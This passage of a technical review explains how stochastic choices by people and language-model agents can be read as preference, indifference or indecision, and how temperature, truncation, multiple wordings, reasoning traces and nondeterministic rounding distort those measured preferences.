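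Researchers still disagree about whether ordinary inconsistency is deliberate, when repeats are far apart and unannounced. Agranov and Ortoleva believe that much of it is, because the students who varied their choices when a question was repeated in a row were mostly the ones who had varied them earlier. The Zurich experiment is strong evidence against this in most cases. It did not test what people do when they expect repeats, because its students never faced the same pair twice in a row.

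### Following the mouse

In *Deliberate Stochastic Choice*, Adamo and Coricelli repeated Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment with 49 students at the University of Southern California. To look for traces of the decision process, they recorded the path of the mouse from the bottom of the screen to the chosen gamble. A path that bends towards the other gamble suggests that the person was torn between the two. Adamo and Coricelli measured the bend as the area between the path and a straight line.

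The basic pattern appeared again, with 84% of students varying their choices when the repeats were far apart and 65% when they came in a row. When the repeats came in a row, the path was most curved on the first choice and much straighter on the next two. When they were far apart, the curvature stayed the same from one repeat to the next, although the students answered faster. This partly answers the objection about familiarity, because if seeing a pair before were enough to straighten the path, the distant repeats should have straightened it at least a little. The answer is only partial because a student who has just seen the pair is more familiar with it than one who saw it ten questions ago.

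Adamo and Coricelli conclude that the distant variation was also deliberate. Twelve students had been inconsistent on a pair where one gamble dominated the other, and their paths were more erratic when they switched answers. When the other 37 switched answers between repetitions that were far apart, their paths were no more curved than when they chose consistently. Adamo and Coricelli take this as a sign that these students were balancing their answers over time rather than wavering.

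That inference is weak because nobody had told the students that the questions would return, so they had no clear reason to balance answers across repeats. Finding no difference among 37 people also does little to show that none exists. Unlike Agranov and Ortoleva, Adamo and Coricelli found no significant correlation on the hard pairs between varying answers when the repeats were far apart and varying them when the repeats came in a row. One would expect a correlation if both kinds of variation had the same deliberate source. When they fitted two simple models to the choices, expected utility with errors did better than a model with deliberate coin flips, though they consider the comparison inconclusive.

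### Offering people their own mixtures

Someone who picks a mixture may prefer it to either gamble, or may only be showing which gamble they lean toward. Adeney (2026), in *Motivating Mixtures*, separated these motives with a second question. Participants first divided the probability between two gambles, A and B, and then between A and the mixture they had just made.

Suppose a person puts 70% on A and 30% on B, and then divides 100% between A and that 70/30 mixture. If the mixture is their favourite, they should put everything on it, since adding more of A would move them away from it. If the 70% instead reflects a noisy preference for A, they should put more than half on A, because A is better for them than a mixture that contains some B. A person who cannot compare the gambles may prefer not to answer, so Adeney also let participants skip a question and receive a substitute gamble they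 could not see in advance.

The experiment had 900 online participants and three versions. In one version, participants set the proportions once, and in another they chose repeatedly between the two gambles. Participants skipped 10 to 15% of the first questions. In about half of the remaining answers, they put everything on one gamble. Of the answers that mixed the two gambles, 75 to 80% fitted the noisy preference and fewer than 15% fitted a strict preference for the mixture.

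The strict preference for mixtures is harder to satisfy than the noisy preference. Adeney counted an answer as a strict preference only if it put at least 90% on the mixture, while any share above half on the favoured side could fit the noisy preference. Someone who picked at random among the 11 possible shares, in steps of 10 percentage points, would put at least 90% on the mixture 18% of the time. Adeney therefore compared the results with simulated random choices. The noisy pattern was significantly more common than chance, and the strict preference for mixtures was significantly less common.

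This is strong evidence against the cautious hedge as the usual motive, because a hedger cares about the final odds and already has the best ones. It is much weaker evidence against a taste for the act of mixing. For example, the agent with a taste for entropy values A at 0.85 and B at 0 and mixes 70/30, so it values its own mixture at 0.7 × 0.85, or about 0.6. If offered a choice between A and this mixture, it would mix again, choosing A with probability 56%, which would count as noise in Adeney's test. Agranov and colleagues found that a model of this general kind, in which people like to randomize between gambles whatever the final odds, described their mixers reasonably well, including those who mixed over dominated bets.

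## Indifference and indecision

Some of Adeney's participants skipped questions, perhaps because they could not compare the two gambles. People who cannot compare two options are undecided rather than indifferent, though their choices may look like those of indifferent people until one option gets slightly better.

### Two ways to have no preference

Decision theorists define both conditions with the relation "at least as good as".

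| Is A at least as good as B? | Is B at least as good as A? | The agent |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | prefers A |
| No | Yes | prefers B |
| Yes | Yes | is indifferent |
| No | No | is undecided |

Standard utility theory assumes that rankings are complete, which excludes the case in the last row. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) presents a formal model in which indecision arises because a person's priorities favour different options.

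Suppose a nurse has two job offers, one from a city hospital and one from a village clinic near her parents, and prefers neither. The hospital then adds a €200 signing bonus. She would certainly rather have the hospital job with the bonus than without it. If the two original offers were exactly equal, she must now prefer the hospital:

$$\text{hospital + bonus} \succ \text{hospital} \sim \text{clinic} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{hospital + bonus} \succ \text{clinic}$$

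Here $\succ$ means "better than" and $\sim$ means "equal to". The inference relies only on transitivity. If she still has no preference after the bonus, she was undecided. This is the sweetening test, and philosophers call the reasoning behind it the small-improvement argument.

*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) applies the argument to a student of Jean-Paul Sartre who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. A slightly better chance of helping the war effort would not have settled his choice. Wang adds that better information might not have helped either, since the student could have known exactly what each option would achieve and still not have known how to weigh the two.

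Philosophers disagree about how two options compare when neither is better and they are not equal. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues that such options, for example careers in accounting and skydiving, can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. *The small improvement argument* (2008) replies that the test cannot distinguish incomparable options from options for which "better than" is too vague to settle the comparison. A minority holds that there is always a right answer and the person doesn't know it. The nurse could remain undecided after the bonus on any of these views, so her choices would not settle the dispute.

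A more practical problem is that small differences may be hard to perceive. In standard random utility models, any change in utility, however small, breaks a tie. Smith's *The random thickness of indifference* considers preferences with "thick" indifference, which can survive a small change. Suppose the nurse notices only utility differences above 1, and the hospital job is worth 0 to her, the clinic job 0.8, and the hospital job with the bonus 1.2. She notices the bonus when she compares the two hospital offers, but she notices no difference between either of them and the clinic job. She looks undecided, although she values everything on a single scale.

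A larger bonus can rule out limited perception. If two options differ by no more than the threshold, improving one by more than twice the threshold must settle the choice. So if the nurse notices €200 on its own, and utility rises in proportion to money, €400 should be enough. If she still has no preference with a €2,000 bonus, limited perception is a poor explanation.

### Picking when reasons run out

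The nurse may have to take one of the jobs anyway. The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished choosing from picking. Sunstein explains in *Picking vs. Choosing* that people choose when they take an option because they prefer it, and pick when their preferences are symmetrical and no reason decides the matter. A shopper who wants one of twenty identical cans of soup has to pick. Ullmann-Margalit later stressed that a great deal may be at stake in picking, since it is defined by the balance of reasons.

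This definition fits indifference best. An undecided agent has reasons on both sides, and neither side outweighs the other, yet the two are not exactly balanced. The agent can still pick an option arbitrarily. Wang thinks this is fine for a choice between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, but that Sartre's student ought to deliberate until he forms a preference. Wang calls forming a preference this way "resolving" a hard choice, and argues that current AI agents can pick but lack the autonomy to resolve, because resolving would require them to modify their own objectives.

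Wang also argues that agents designed as optimisers cannot identify indecision. An agent that scores each option with a weighted sum always finds either that one score is higher or that the scores are equal. Wang acknowledges that language models need separate treatment. A model's logits may be inconsistent from one prompt to the next, so it can behave as if it were undecided when the company compares its choices before and after a discount.

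Picking weakens the link between choice and preference. Danan, in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, notes that if preferences are complete, a person who chooses one of two options must like it at least as much as the other. This doesn't follow if preferences are incomplete, because an undecided person still has to choose one. If the purchasing agent picks, its 70 orders to A may reflect only how it picks.

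### What a third option can show

Eliaz and Ok (2006) showed in *Indifference or indecisiveness?* that choices can distinguish indecision from indifference. Many economists had believed that the preferences revealed by choices had to be complete.

Suppose, as in the earlier hedging example, that supplier A scores 6 on cost and 3 on reliability, while B scores 1 and 8. The agent prefers one supplier to another only if it is at least as good on both criteria and better on one. Supplier A+ is A with a small discount, which raises its cost score to 7. If the company could see every supplier that the agent is willing to take from each menu, it would find this:

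| Menu | Suppliers the agent is willing to take |
|---|---|
| A, B | A, B |
| A+, B | A+, B |
| A, A+ | A+ |
| A, A+, B | A+, B |

An agent with a complete ranking could not produce the last row. For such an agent, the first row would mean that A and B were tied, so if it was willing to take B from the full menu, it would also have to be willing to take A. Economists call this requirement the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under Eliaz and Ok's relaxed version, the agent must be willing to take A from a menu only if, for each supplier it does take from that menu, it has been willing to take A when that supplier was available. The agent has never taken A when A+ was available, so it may drop A.

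Their approach counts two options as indifferent if every option better than one is better than the other, and every option worse than one is worse than the other. A and B fail this condition because A+ is better than A but not better than B. *Regular preorders and behavioral indifference* (2016) shows that the condition puts no extra restriction on the choices themselves, so it is only a rule for labelling them. If the company never offers a third supplier that compares differently with A and B, it cannot tell whether the agent is indifferent or undecided.

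### Three patterns of choice

The company observes how often the agent takes each supplier, and has no list of the suppliers it would be willing to take. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, bridge this gap by asking which options have a positive probability. Choices are "induced by indifference" if there is one complete ranking such that, on every menu $S$,

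$$P(x, S) > 0 \quad \text{if and only if} \quad x \text{ is among the best options in } S$$

If such a ranking exists, the agent's choices between two options reveal it. The agent prefers A to B if it always takes A, and is indifferent if it sometimes takes each. Ok and Tserenjigmid give three examples, shown here with suppliers A, B and C.

| | A over B | A over C | B over C | From all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
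| First pattern | 50% | 100% | 100% | A 50%, B 50% |
| Second pattern | 99% | 100% | 100% | A 99%, B 1% |
| Third pattern | 50% | 50% | 100% | A 50%, B 50% |

The first pattern fits indifference well. A and B are tied, and both are better than C.

The second pattern also meets the definition, which depends only on whether a probability is zero. The agent could be indifferent and break ties heavily in favour of A. But Ok and Tserenjigmid find it more plausible that the agent prefers A and occasionally makes a mistake or changes its mood.

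Indifference cannot explain the third pattern. If A is tied with both B and C, then B and C must be tied with each other, yet the agent always takes B over C. A more natural reading is that the agent ranks B above C but cannot compare either with A. If B is C with a small discount, this is the same as the sweetening test.

Ok and Tserenjigmid cover such cases by defining choices "induced by lack of strict preference", where an option has a positive probability exactly when nothing else on the menu is strictly better. Under indifference, C would have to receive some orders from the full menu, because the agent sometimes chooses C over A and A receives orders there. Under lack of strict preference, C would receive orders from the full menu only if the agent also sometimes chose it over B. The agent never does, so C can drop out of the full-menu orders.

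### Why language models pass trivially

At any positive temperature, softmax sampling from the whole vocabulary gives every supplier on every menu some chance of being chosen. The choices are therefore "induced by indifference" under a ranking that ties all the suppliers, including one that is worse than A in every respect. An agent that orders from A 99.9999% of the time meets this condition, as does one that splits its orders evenly.

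*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that when training penalizes departures from a reference model, the optimal policy still gives every action a nonzero probability, as long as the reference model does.

Ok and Tserenjigmid point out that any rule that gives every option a positive probability passes trivially, and they regard the test as necessary but not sufficient. They also call choices "compatible with experimentation" when an agent usually takes the best option but sometimes tries worse ones. Softmax choices also fit this definition if options are ranked by their logits. The same 70/30 split is therefore compatible with a ranking in which A and B are tied and with one in which A is better.

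Some options may never appear in a finite sample. An option with a 1% probability has a 37% chance of being absent from 100 runs. Whether the agent seems to strictly prefer A could therefore depend on how many times the company ran it.

In 1959, Donald Davidson and Jacob Marschak warned that treating every inconsistency as indifference "would probably make indifference all-pervasive". *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility* (Dohmen and Gerasimou, 2024) quotes this warning and reports an experiment that required ties between options to be consistent with one another. In Britain and Germany, 308 people chose from 15 menus of gambles five times each and could avoid choosing at a small expected cost. About a quarter behaved like utility maximizers in all 75 decisions, and about half of these revealed at least one tie. Some changes of answer are therefore consistent with a stable, complete ranking,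 but only if the ties they imply also fit the person's other choices.

### Setting a threshold

One repair is to ignore options that the agent takes too rarely. Balakrishnan, Ok and Ortoleva (2021), in *Inferential Choice Theory*, count an option as a genuine choice if

$$P(x, S) \geq \lambda \max_{y \in S} P(y, S)$$

where the analyst sets $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. With two options, the cut-off is a probability of $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, so a $\lambda$ of 0.5 requires at least one-third. To allow for sampling error, they exclude an option only if the data reject the hypothesis that its true probability reaches the cut-off. With six or fewer repetitions at the usual 5% level, every option that the agent takes even once counts. With 50 repetitions and $\lambda$ equal to 1, an option counts if the agent takes it 19 times but not if it takes it 18 times.

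For the company's 30 orders out of 100, B counts as a genuine choice if $\lambda$ is below about 0.6. The company cannot tell from the data whether 0.5 or 0.7 is the better value. Balakrishnan and colleagues suggest a higher $\lambda$ where mistakes are likely, so the company needs some idea of how noisy the agent is before it can use the method.

The threshold can also make ordinary noise look like indecision. Take the earlier random utility example, in which the agent chooses A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70% of the time and A over C 84% of the time. If $\lambda$ is 0.3, the cut-off is 23%. B then counts as a choice against A, and C counts as a choice against B, but C does not count against A. This has the same form as Ok and Tserenjigmid's third pattern, although the agent has one set of values and can compare all three suppliers. (The cut-off also corresponds to a logit gap of $T\ln(1/\lambda)$,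 so the verdict can change with the temperature.)

### Better evidence than a threshold

The company could instead measure what a discount is worth to the agent before using it as a sweetener. It would offer B at both the old price and a lower one, and adjust the discount until the agent chose the lower price 84% of the time. If the agent's values are fixed and the noise is independent and Gumbel-distributed, this discount moves B from 0.85 below A to 0.85 above it, so the agent should choose the discounted B over A 70% of the time. If B's share stays near 30%, this kind of noise is a poor explanation and indecision becomes more likely. A hundred runs are enough to tell 70% from 30%.

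This comparison assumes that the noise is the same for both pairs. Two offers that differ only in price are easy to compare, so the agent may nearly always take the cheaper one even if the discount matters little to it. A similar problem arises if the agent's criterion changes from run to run. It prefers B with the discount to B without it on every run, but may still order from A whenever it decides by cost.

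A compromise option can help distinguish changing criteria from indecision. Supplier C, which scores 4 on both cost and reliability, beats A on reliability and B on cost. An agent that follows one criterion per run sometimes takes C when the only alternative is A or B, but never when all three are available, because A is best on cost and B is best on reliability. An undecided agent that picks among all suppliers that no other supplier beats on both criteria should take C on some runs. Ok and Tserenjigmid use a similar ranking pattern to show that some random utility models do not fit a lack of strict preference.

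Experimenters can also let people avoid choosing a single option. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) studied people who could defer. In one group, a model with incomplete preferences explained the behaviour of most participants who were not fully rational better than rational choice did. In this model, a person chooses when one option is the most preferred and defers otherwise. Balakrishnan and colleagues describe another method, in which people may select several options for a small payment and then receive one of their selections at random. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) also let people choose more than one option.

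Language models may not choose a "no preference" option when they should. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B a set of stated preferences and asked them to compare bundles of items. In 60 comparisons the preferences did not determine an answer, and in another 60 one bundle was clearly better. Both models answered every clear case correctly but almost never gave the correct answer, "can't decide", in the others. They tended to use a lexicographic rule instead, comparing bundles by the most important item and considering the next only to break a tie. The preferences were someone else's, so the result does not show whether the models have gaps in their own. It does mean that when a purchasing agent doesn't use a "no preference" button, this is only weak evidence that it has a preference.

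### Why indifference need not be 50/50

An indifferent agent has no reason to favour A or to split its orders evenly. Ok and Tserenjigmid's definition allows any split that gives every tied option a positive share. Buchanan and Foster expect an indifferent model to give each of two labels half the probability only if it has no bias towards the first label.

An agent could break every tie by choosing the first supplier on the list. It would then order from A on all 100 runs, and a test based on positive probabilities would wrongly find a strict preference for A. Swapping the order of the quotes would reveal this habit, but not a habit of choosing the supplier with the more familiar name.

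The company can measure such habits by giving A and B identical terms. If the agent still splits its orders 70/30, the original split is no evidence that it prefers A's terms. The agent might still favor A as a supplier, for example because it believes A is more reliable, so the company should repeat the test with invented names.

Training can also leave an uneven split between options that it rewards equally. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes training with a penalty for departing from a reference model as preserving that model's policy while tilting it by the reward. Equal rewards don't change the relative odds of A and B, so if the reference model chose A over B 80% of the time, the optimal split is still 80/20.

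Equal rewards in training do not guarantee that such a model will react to a sweetener as an indifferent agent should. If training also rewards a discount on B, B's share at the optimum rises from 20% to only 23% when the extra reward is 0.2 times the weight of the penalty, and to 97% when it is 5 times that weight.

In practice, training can also move a model away from the reference ratio. Suppose a model chooses supplier A 40% of the time, supplier B 10% and an unacceptable supplier 50%, and receives a reward of 1 for A or B and 0 for the unacceptable one. A basic reinforcement learning update changes each option's logit in proportion to the option's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward, which is 0.5 here. A's logit rises four times as much as B's (0.20 against 0.05), so A's lead over B grows even though both earn the same reward.

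*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this kind of collapse to the goal of maximizing expected reward, and argues that a penalty for leaving the reference model only counteracts the collapse. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that in small test models trained from eight random base models, nearly all outputs became valid while their variety fell towards zero in every case. So a purchasing agent could end up ordering from A 99% of the time even if its training never rewarded A more than B.

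## How temperature and sampling settings change the measured preference

A purchasing agent that orders from supplier A 99% of the time may have only a weak preference for A. If one token determines the order, the split depends on the logit gap divided by the temperature. At a temperature of 0.2, a gap of 1 produces a 99% share for A.

### The gap divided by the temperature

Under softmax sampling, the log odds of A over B are

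$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{u_A - u_B}{T}$$

The table gives A's share for three gaps at four temperatures.

| Logit gap | T = 2 | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 52% | 55% | 60% | 73% |
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 88% | 99% |
| 2 | 73% | 88% | 98% | over 99.9% |

A share of 73% appears in every row. A weak preference sampled at a low temperature looks the same as a strong one at a high temperature, so the company can recover the gap only if it knows the temperature. Buchanan and Foster point out that running different prompts at different temperatures doesn't help, because temperature rescales every gap in the same way. They suggest repeating the whole experiment at another fixed temperature as a check. The measured slopes should then change in proportion, while trade-offs, such as how much extra return it takes for a model to choose a riskier option, should stay the same.

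Low temperatures also make the size of the gap harder to measure. With a gap of 1 and a temperature of 0.2, there is a 51% chance that all 100 orders go to A, in which case the company could not distinguish a gap of 1 from a gap of 2 or 10. High temperatures make the estimate noisier, because the company has to multiply the measured log odds by the temperature, which multiplies the sampling error too. For a gap of 1 and 100 runs, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 0.41 at a temperature of 2, 0.23 at 1 and 0.15 at 0.5.

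At temperature zero, an agent's choices reflect only the order of the logits, so they don't show when two options are tied. As the temperature approaches zero, the softmax formula gives tied top tokens equal probability. Greedy decoding instead typically picks the tied token with the lowest number in the vocabulary, as Hydari and Iqbal explain. An agent that is indifferent between two suppliers would therefore order from the same one every time.

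### How a lower temperature can reverse the choice

So far each supplier has had one token. Suppose instead that the agent answers in its own words. Answers that mean A all start with one token, which has a probability of 0.4. Answers that mean B start with either of two tokens, which have a probability of 0.3 each. Temperature raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results, so

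$$P(B) = \frac{2 \times 0.3^{1/T}}{0.4^{1/T} + 2 \times 0.3^{1/T}}$$

B gets 60% of the orders at a temperature of 1, 53% at 0.5, 39% at 0.25, and none under greedy decoding.

Buchanan and Foster give a formula for the combined logit of several tokens that mean the same thing, $T \ln \sum_r \exp(u_r/T)$. For two tokens with equal logits, this is the logit of one of them plus $T \ln 2$, so B's second wording adds $0.69T$ to its combined logit. The logit of A's token is higher than that of each of B's tokens by ln(0.4/0.3), or 0.29. B therefore has the higher combined logit only at temperatures above about 0.42.

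At low temperature, A wins here only because B has two wordings, which has nothing to do with the suppliers' terms, so the result is not the agent's real preference with the noise removed. A temperature of 1 is the only one at which splitting an answer into several wordings always leaves its total share unchanged. That is a good reason to measure there, but it does not show that the resulting share is a preference.

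### Tokens and whole answers

The result also depends on where the wordings diverge. Suppose both of B's wordings start with the same token, which has a probability of 0.6, and split evenly at the second token. The three complete answers still have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, but lowering the temperature now favours B.

| Temperature | B's share if its wordings differ at the first token | B's share if they differ at the second token |
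|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 53% | 69% |
| 0.25 | 39% | 84% |
| Greedy decoding | 0% | 100% |

*A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) distinguishes local temperature, which changes the probabilities of each next token, from global temperature, which changes the probabilities of complete texts. For a complete answer $y$, global temperature gives

$$P_{\text{global}}(y) = \frac{p(y)^{1/T}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^{1/T}}$$

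This depends only on the probabilities of complete answers, so B would get 53% at 0.5 and 39% at 0.25 wherever its wordings diverged. The temperature setting in ordinary software is local. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a short proof that the two differ. Local temperature rescales at every step, so an answer's probability becomes

$$P_{\text{local}}(y) = \frac{p(y)^{1/T}}{\prod_t Z_t}, \qquad Z_t = \sum_v p(v \mid y_{<t})^{1/T}$$

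where $y_{<t}$ is the text before step $t$. The two agree only if the product of the $Z_t$ is the same for every answer. In the last column of the table, at a temperature of 0.25, an answer for B passes through a second step with $Z_2 = 2 \times 0.5^4 = 0.125$. An answer for A has only one possible continuation, so its $Z_2$ is 1. Dividing by 0.125 makes B's weight eight times as large, which is enough to overturn A's lead.

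Local temperature thus does not account for how uncertain the later steps are. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) observes that local temperature favours tokens with several unlikely continuations, while global temperature favours tokens with a few likely ones. A later paper with the same main title, *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), constructs two-token texts where the two methods favour different first tokens. Varying the local temperature from step to step cannot fix this mismatch, according to *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020). If two first tokens are equally likely, every local temperature keeps them equally likely, whatever follows them. Exact global sampling is impractical because it requires summing over all possible texts.

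The same applies to sequences of actions. If the agent has one standard plan that leads to A and dozens of plans that lead to B, a lower temperature could favour either supplier, depending on where the plans diverge. The company therefore can't calculate a utility gap by multiplying the log odds from its completed orders by the temperature. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) similarly warns researchers who use language models as survey respondents that changing the temperature can bias the average response as well as its spread.

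### Truncation makes rare choices impossible

Many systems discard unlikely tokens before they sample. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) describes a third method, ε-sampling, which keeps every token with a probability above a fixed threshold. In each case the software rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.

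At a temperature of 1, Hydari and Iqbal's customer-service agent denies the request 2% of the time. Setting top-p to 0.95 eliminates denials, because the other three possible steps cover 98% of the probability. At a temperature of 2 with the same top-p, those three steps cover only 92%, so the software keeps all four and the agent denies 8% of requests. An agent that never took some action in 10,000 test runs might therefore start taking it if someone changes a setting.

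Truncation also affects tests for indifference. Models pass these tests trivially when they sample from the whole vocabulary, because every option has a nonzero probability. Truncation reduces some probabilities to zero, but which ones depends on the setting. With top-p at 0.65, an agent whose probabilities are 70/30 in favor of A orders from A every time, because A's probability alone exceeds the cutoff, and the agent appears to have a strict preference.

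Truncation can produce a violation of regularity. Suppose the company adds supplier C, with half of B's weight, so that the full probabilities become 61%, 26% and 13%. A alone no longer reaches 65%, so the software keeps both A and B and rescales them to 70% and 30%. Adding an option that the agent never takes has raised B's share from zero to 30%. At a top-p of 0.95, if the original probabilities were 96% and 4%, the same change would raise B's share from zero to 4%. Since a deliberate hedge can also violate regularity, the company should turn truncation off before it treats a violation as evidence of hedging.

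### Labels and forced answers

Researchers often ask for a one-letter answer to avoid the problem of multiple wordings, but even a letter can correspond to several tokens. In the Llama 3.1 models that Buchanan and Foster tested, seven tokens stand for A and eight for B, including lower-case versions and versions with a leading space. Buchanan and Foster added up the probabilities of all the tokens for each letter. They also tried randomly chosen tokens as labels and found no meaningful difference.

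Some of the probability may fall on tokens that are not valid answers. Llama 3.1 70B gave about a quarter of its probability to such tokens, and Buchanan and Foster mention that some models begin with a formatting character such as an asterisk. If the company ignores those tokens and rescales the rest, it assumes that the agent would have divided the ignored probability among the valid answers in the same proportions.

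Raising the temperature makes invalid answers much more common. Suppose a model gives answers A and B probabilities of nearly 70% and 30%, and 100,000 other tokens share the remaining 0.1% equally. At a temperature of 2, without truncation, those other tokens would make up 88% of draws. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), a study of how models allocate kidneys to patients, used temperatures of 0, 1 and 2, and resampled gibberish answers until the model gave a clear decision. Resampling doesn't change the odds between A and B when the answer is a single token, but with longer answers it can favour the option that takes fewer words to state, because gibberish has fewer places to appear.

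A forced one-token answer also measures something different from a free one. Buchanan and Foster describe the forced answer as the model's default preference before it reasons. If the purchasing agent normally writes a page of reasoning first, its one-letter answers may predict its orders poorly.

### Chance inside the reasoning

When an agent reasons first, most of the chance may lie in the reasoning. Suppose 70% of its reasoning traces favour A, and the final token agrees with the trace 99% of the time. Anyone who reads the final token's probabilities on a single run will see 99% for A or 99% for B, which corresponds to a gap of 4.6 in one direction or the other. To find the agent's overall split, the company has to average over traces $r$:

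$$P(A) = \sum_r P(r)\,P(A \mid r) = 0.7 \times 0.99 + 0.3 \times 0.01 \approx 0.70$$

For a one-token answer, a single reading of the probabilities gives the exact split. Here, though, averaging the readings from 100 runs reduces the variance of the estimate by only about 5% compared with counting the orders. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* adds that at temperatures other than 1, averaging such readings may not give the right value, because the temperature has already affected the text before the choice.

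Buchanan and Foster compared four small models with and without reasoning. They estimated risk aversion and a scale, which measures how much the logit gap changes per unit of utility.

| Model | Scale, no reasoning | Scale, with reasoning | Risk aversion, no reasoning | Risk aversion, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.039 | 0.182 | 0.0091 | 0.0050 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.237 | 0.0114 | 0.0065 |
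| Gemma 2 9B | 0.249 | 0.260 | 0.0079 | 0.0097 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.311 | 0.608 | 0.0031 | 0.0039 |

The scale rose in all four models, though barely in Gemma, so reasoning generally made their choices more deterministic. Risk aversion also changed, falling by almost half in two models and rising by about a quarter in the other two. Lowering the temperature alone would have left risk aversion the same, so reasoning seems to have changed what these models favoured as well as how consistently they chose it.

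These estimates don't separate variation between traces from variation at the final token. The company could separate them by stopping one trace at several points and sampling 50 continuations from each. If A's share starts at 70% and jumps to nearly 100% after a sentence about price, that sentence probably settled the choice. If the traces that end at B depend on delivery times instead, the agent's criterion varies from run to run. If the share stays near 70% until the final token, the randomness comes from sampling that token. This test requires a model whose reasoning the company can read and restart.

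Some systems also add a selection step. Hydari and Iqbal mention that a vendor may generate several candidate answers and rerank or combine them. If each answer has a 70% chance of being A, a system that takes the majority of five independent answers will order from A 84% of the time. Its orders would look the same as those from a single answer sampled at about half the original temperature.

### Experiments that vary the temperature

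In most published tests, changing the temperature hardly affects how a model ranks its options. *Utility Engineering* (2025) fitted a version of Thurstone's model to language models' choices, usually with ten samples per prompt at a temperature of 1. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the fitted utilities at different temperatures had correlations above 0.99, and the number of samples mattered more than the temperature. These correlations show that the pattern of preferences is stable. They don't show whether temperature changes the measured strength of those preferences, because a correlation is unaffected by scale and would be perfect even if a lower temperature doubled every utility.

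*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) asked Llama 3.3 70B to compare 15 countries on six traits, in five contexts, at temperatures from 0 to 1. The average rank correlation with the results at a temperature of 1 was at least 0.976, and countries moved by no more than 0.54 places on average. The tests for differences between contexts were less stable, with significant results in 22 of 60 comparisons at a temperature of 1 and in 25 to 31 at lower temperatures. This would be expected if lower temperatures turn the same logit gaps into larger differences in choice shares. Lowering the temperature could therefore increase the number of significant effects a study finds.

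Some measures should not depend on temperature. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) gave models 240 choices between hotel rooms and estimated how much the models would pay for each feature. Willingness to pay is the coefficient for a feature divided by the coefficient for price. Temperature divides both coefficients, so it cancels out, at least for one-token answers. A single run at temperature zero gave estimates similar to those from ten runs at 0.7. The runs at 0.7 varied most for Llama 3.3 70B and least for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

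At temperature zero, a model's choices may vary too little to measure a trade-off. When Reusens and colleagues told Gemini 3.1 Pro that the user was a student on a tight budget, it chose the cheaper room every time, so they could not estimate what it would pay for anything else. Sampling at a higher temperature might have produced enough exceptions for an estimate, unless the model's preference for the cheaper room was very strong.

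Adding randomness does not bring out a preference that was hidden at temperature zero. *PriceBench* (2026) retested five models that had chosen bookings by their position in the list, using a temperature of 0.7, a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 40. Four still chose by position. The fifth, Qwen3 0.6B, no longer did so consistently, but its choices had mostly become noisier. Price and the other features explained very little of its behaviour (a pseudo-R² of 0.031, against 0.114 and 0.280 for two models that had responded to the features from the start).

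*Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) compared simulated design preferences with those of real people. The two differed significantly in 41% of tasks with the temperature at 0.2 and in 38% with top-p at 0.2, and neither setting had a significant effect. The simulated choices were also spread too evenly across the options, and reducing the randomness did not help. A 60/40 split produced by a single draw at a temperature of 1 would become 88/12 at 0.2, so the excess spread probably came from something other than the final draw.

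### Why temperature zero is not always repeatable

The answers about Richard Feynman differed at temperature zero because of rounding, which depends on the order of additions. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. The order can change with the batch size, which depends on other users' requests. The common explanation, that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, is not the main cause, because the same matrix multiplication gave identical results when repeated 1,000 times on the same hardware.

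Reusing stored results can also cause this variation. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) studied requests sent one at a time, so that batching could not vary. If a server has recently processed the beginning of a prompt, it can reuse the stored results and compute only the rest. This changes how many tokens it processes at once, which can change the rounding. When the company sends the same prompt 100 times, the first run may compute the whole prompt while the other 99 reuse stored results. The paper also cites a study in which benchmark scores moved by up to 16.6 points when only the serving software changed.

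Preventing these differences makes the server slower. In a Thinking Machines test, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with standard software, 55 seconds with a first version that fixed the order of additions, and 42 seconds with an improved one. *LLM-42* (2026) measured a 56% drop in a server's output when a single request in a batch needed this treatment. A fixed random seed doesn't prevent the differences, because it controls the random draw and not the rounding.

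The softmax formula doesn't apply at temperature zero, so a split of 98 orders for A and two for B doesn't imply the gap of 3.9 that it would at a temperature of 1. The two orders for B suggest a near-tie between tokens somewhere in the agent's text, and their number depends on the server's workload. *Beyond Reproducibility* notes that rounding also shifts the probabilities that software uses at higher temperatures. For a one-token answer sampled 100 times, sampling error would hide a shift of about one percentage point.

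### Who can still choose the settings

Many of these experiments use open models or older commercial ones. Researchers can still set the temperature on these models, but not on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 4.8. Reusens and colleagues left out the GPT-5 family because it does not support a temperature of zero.

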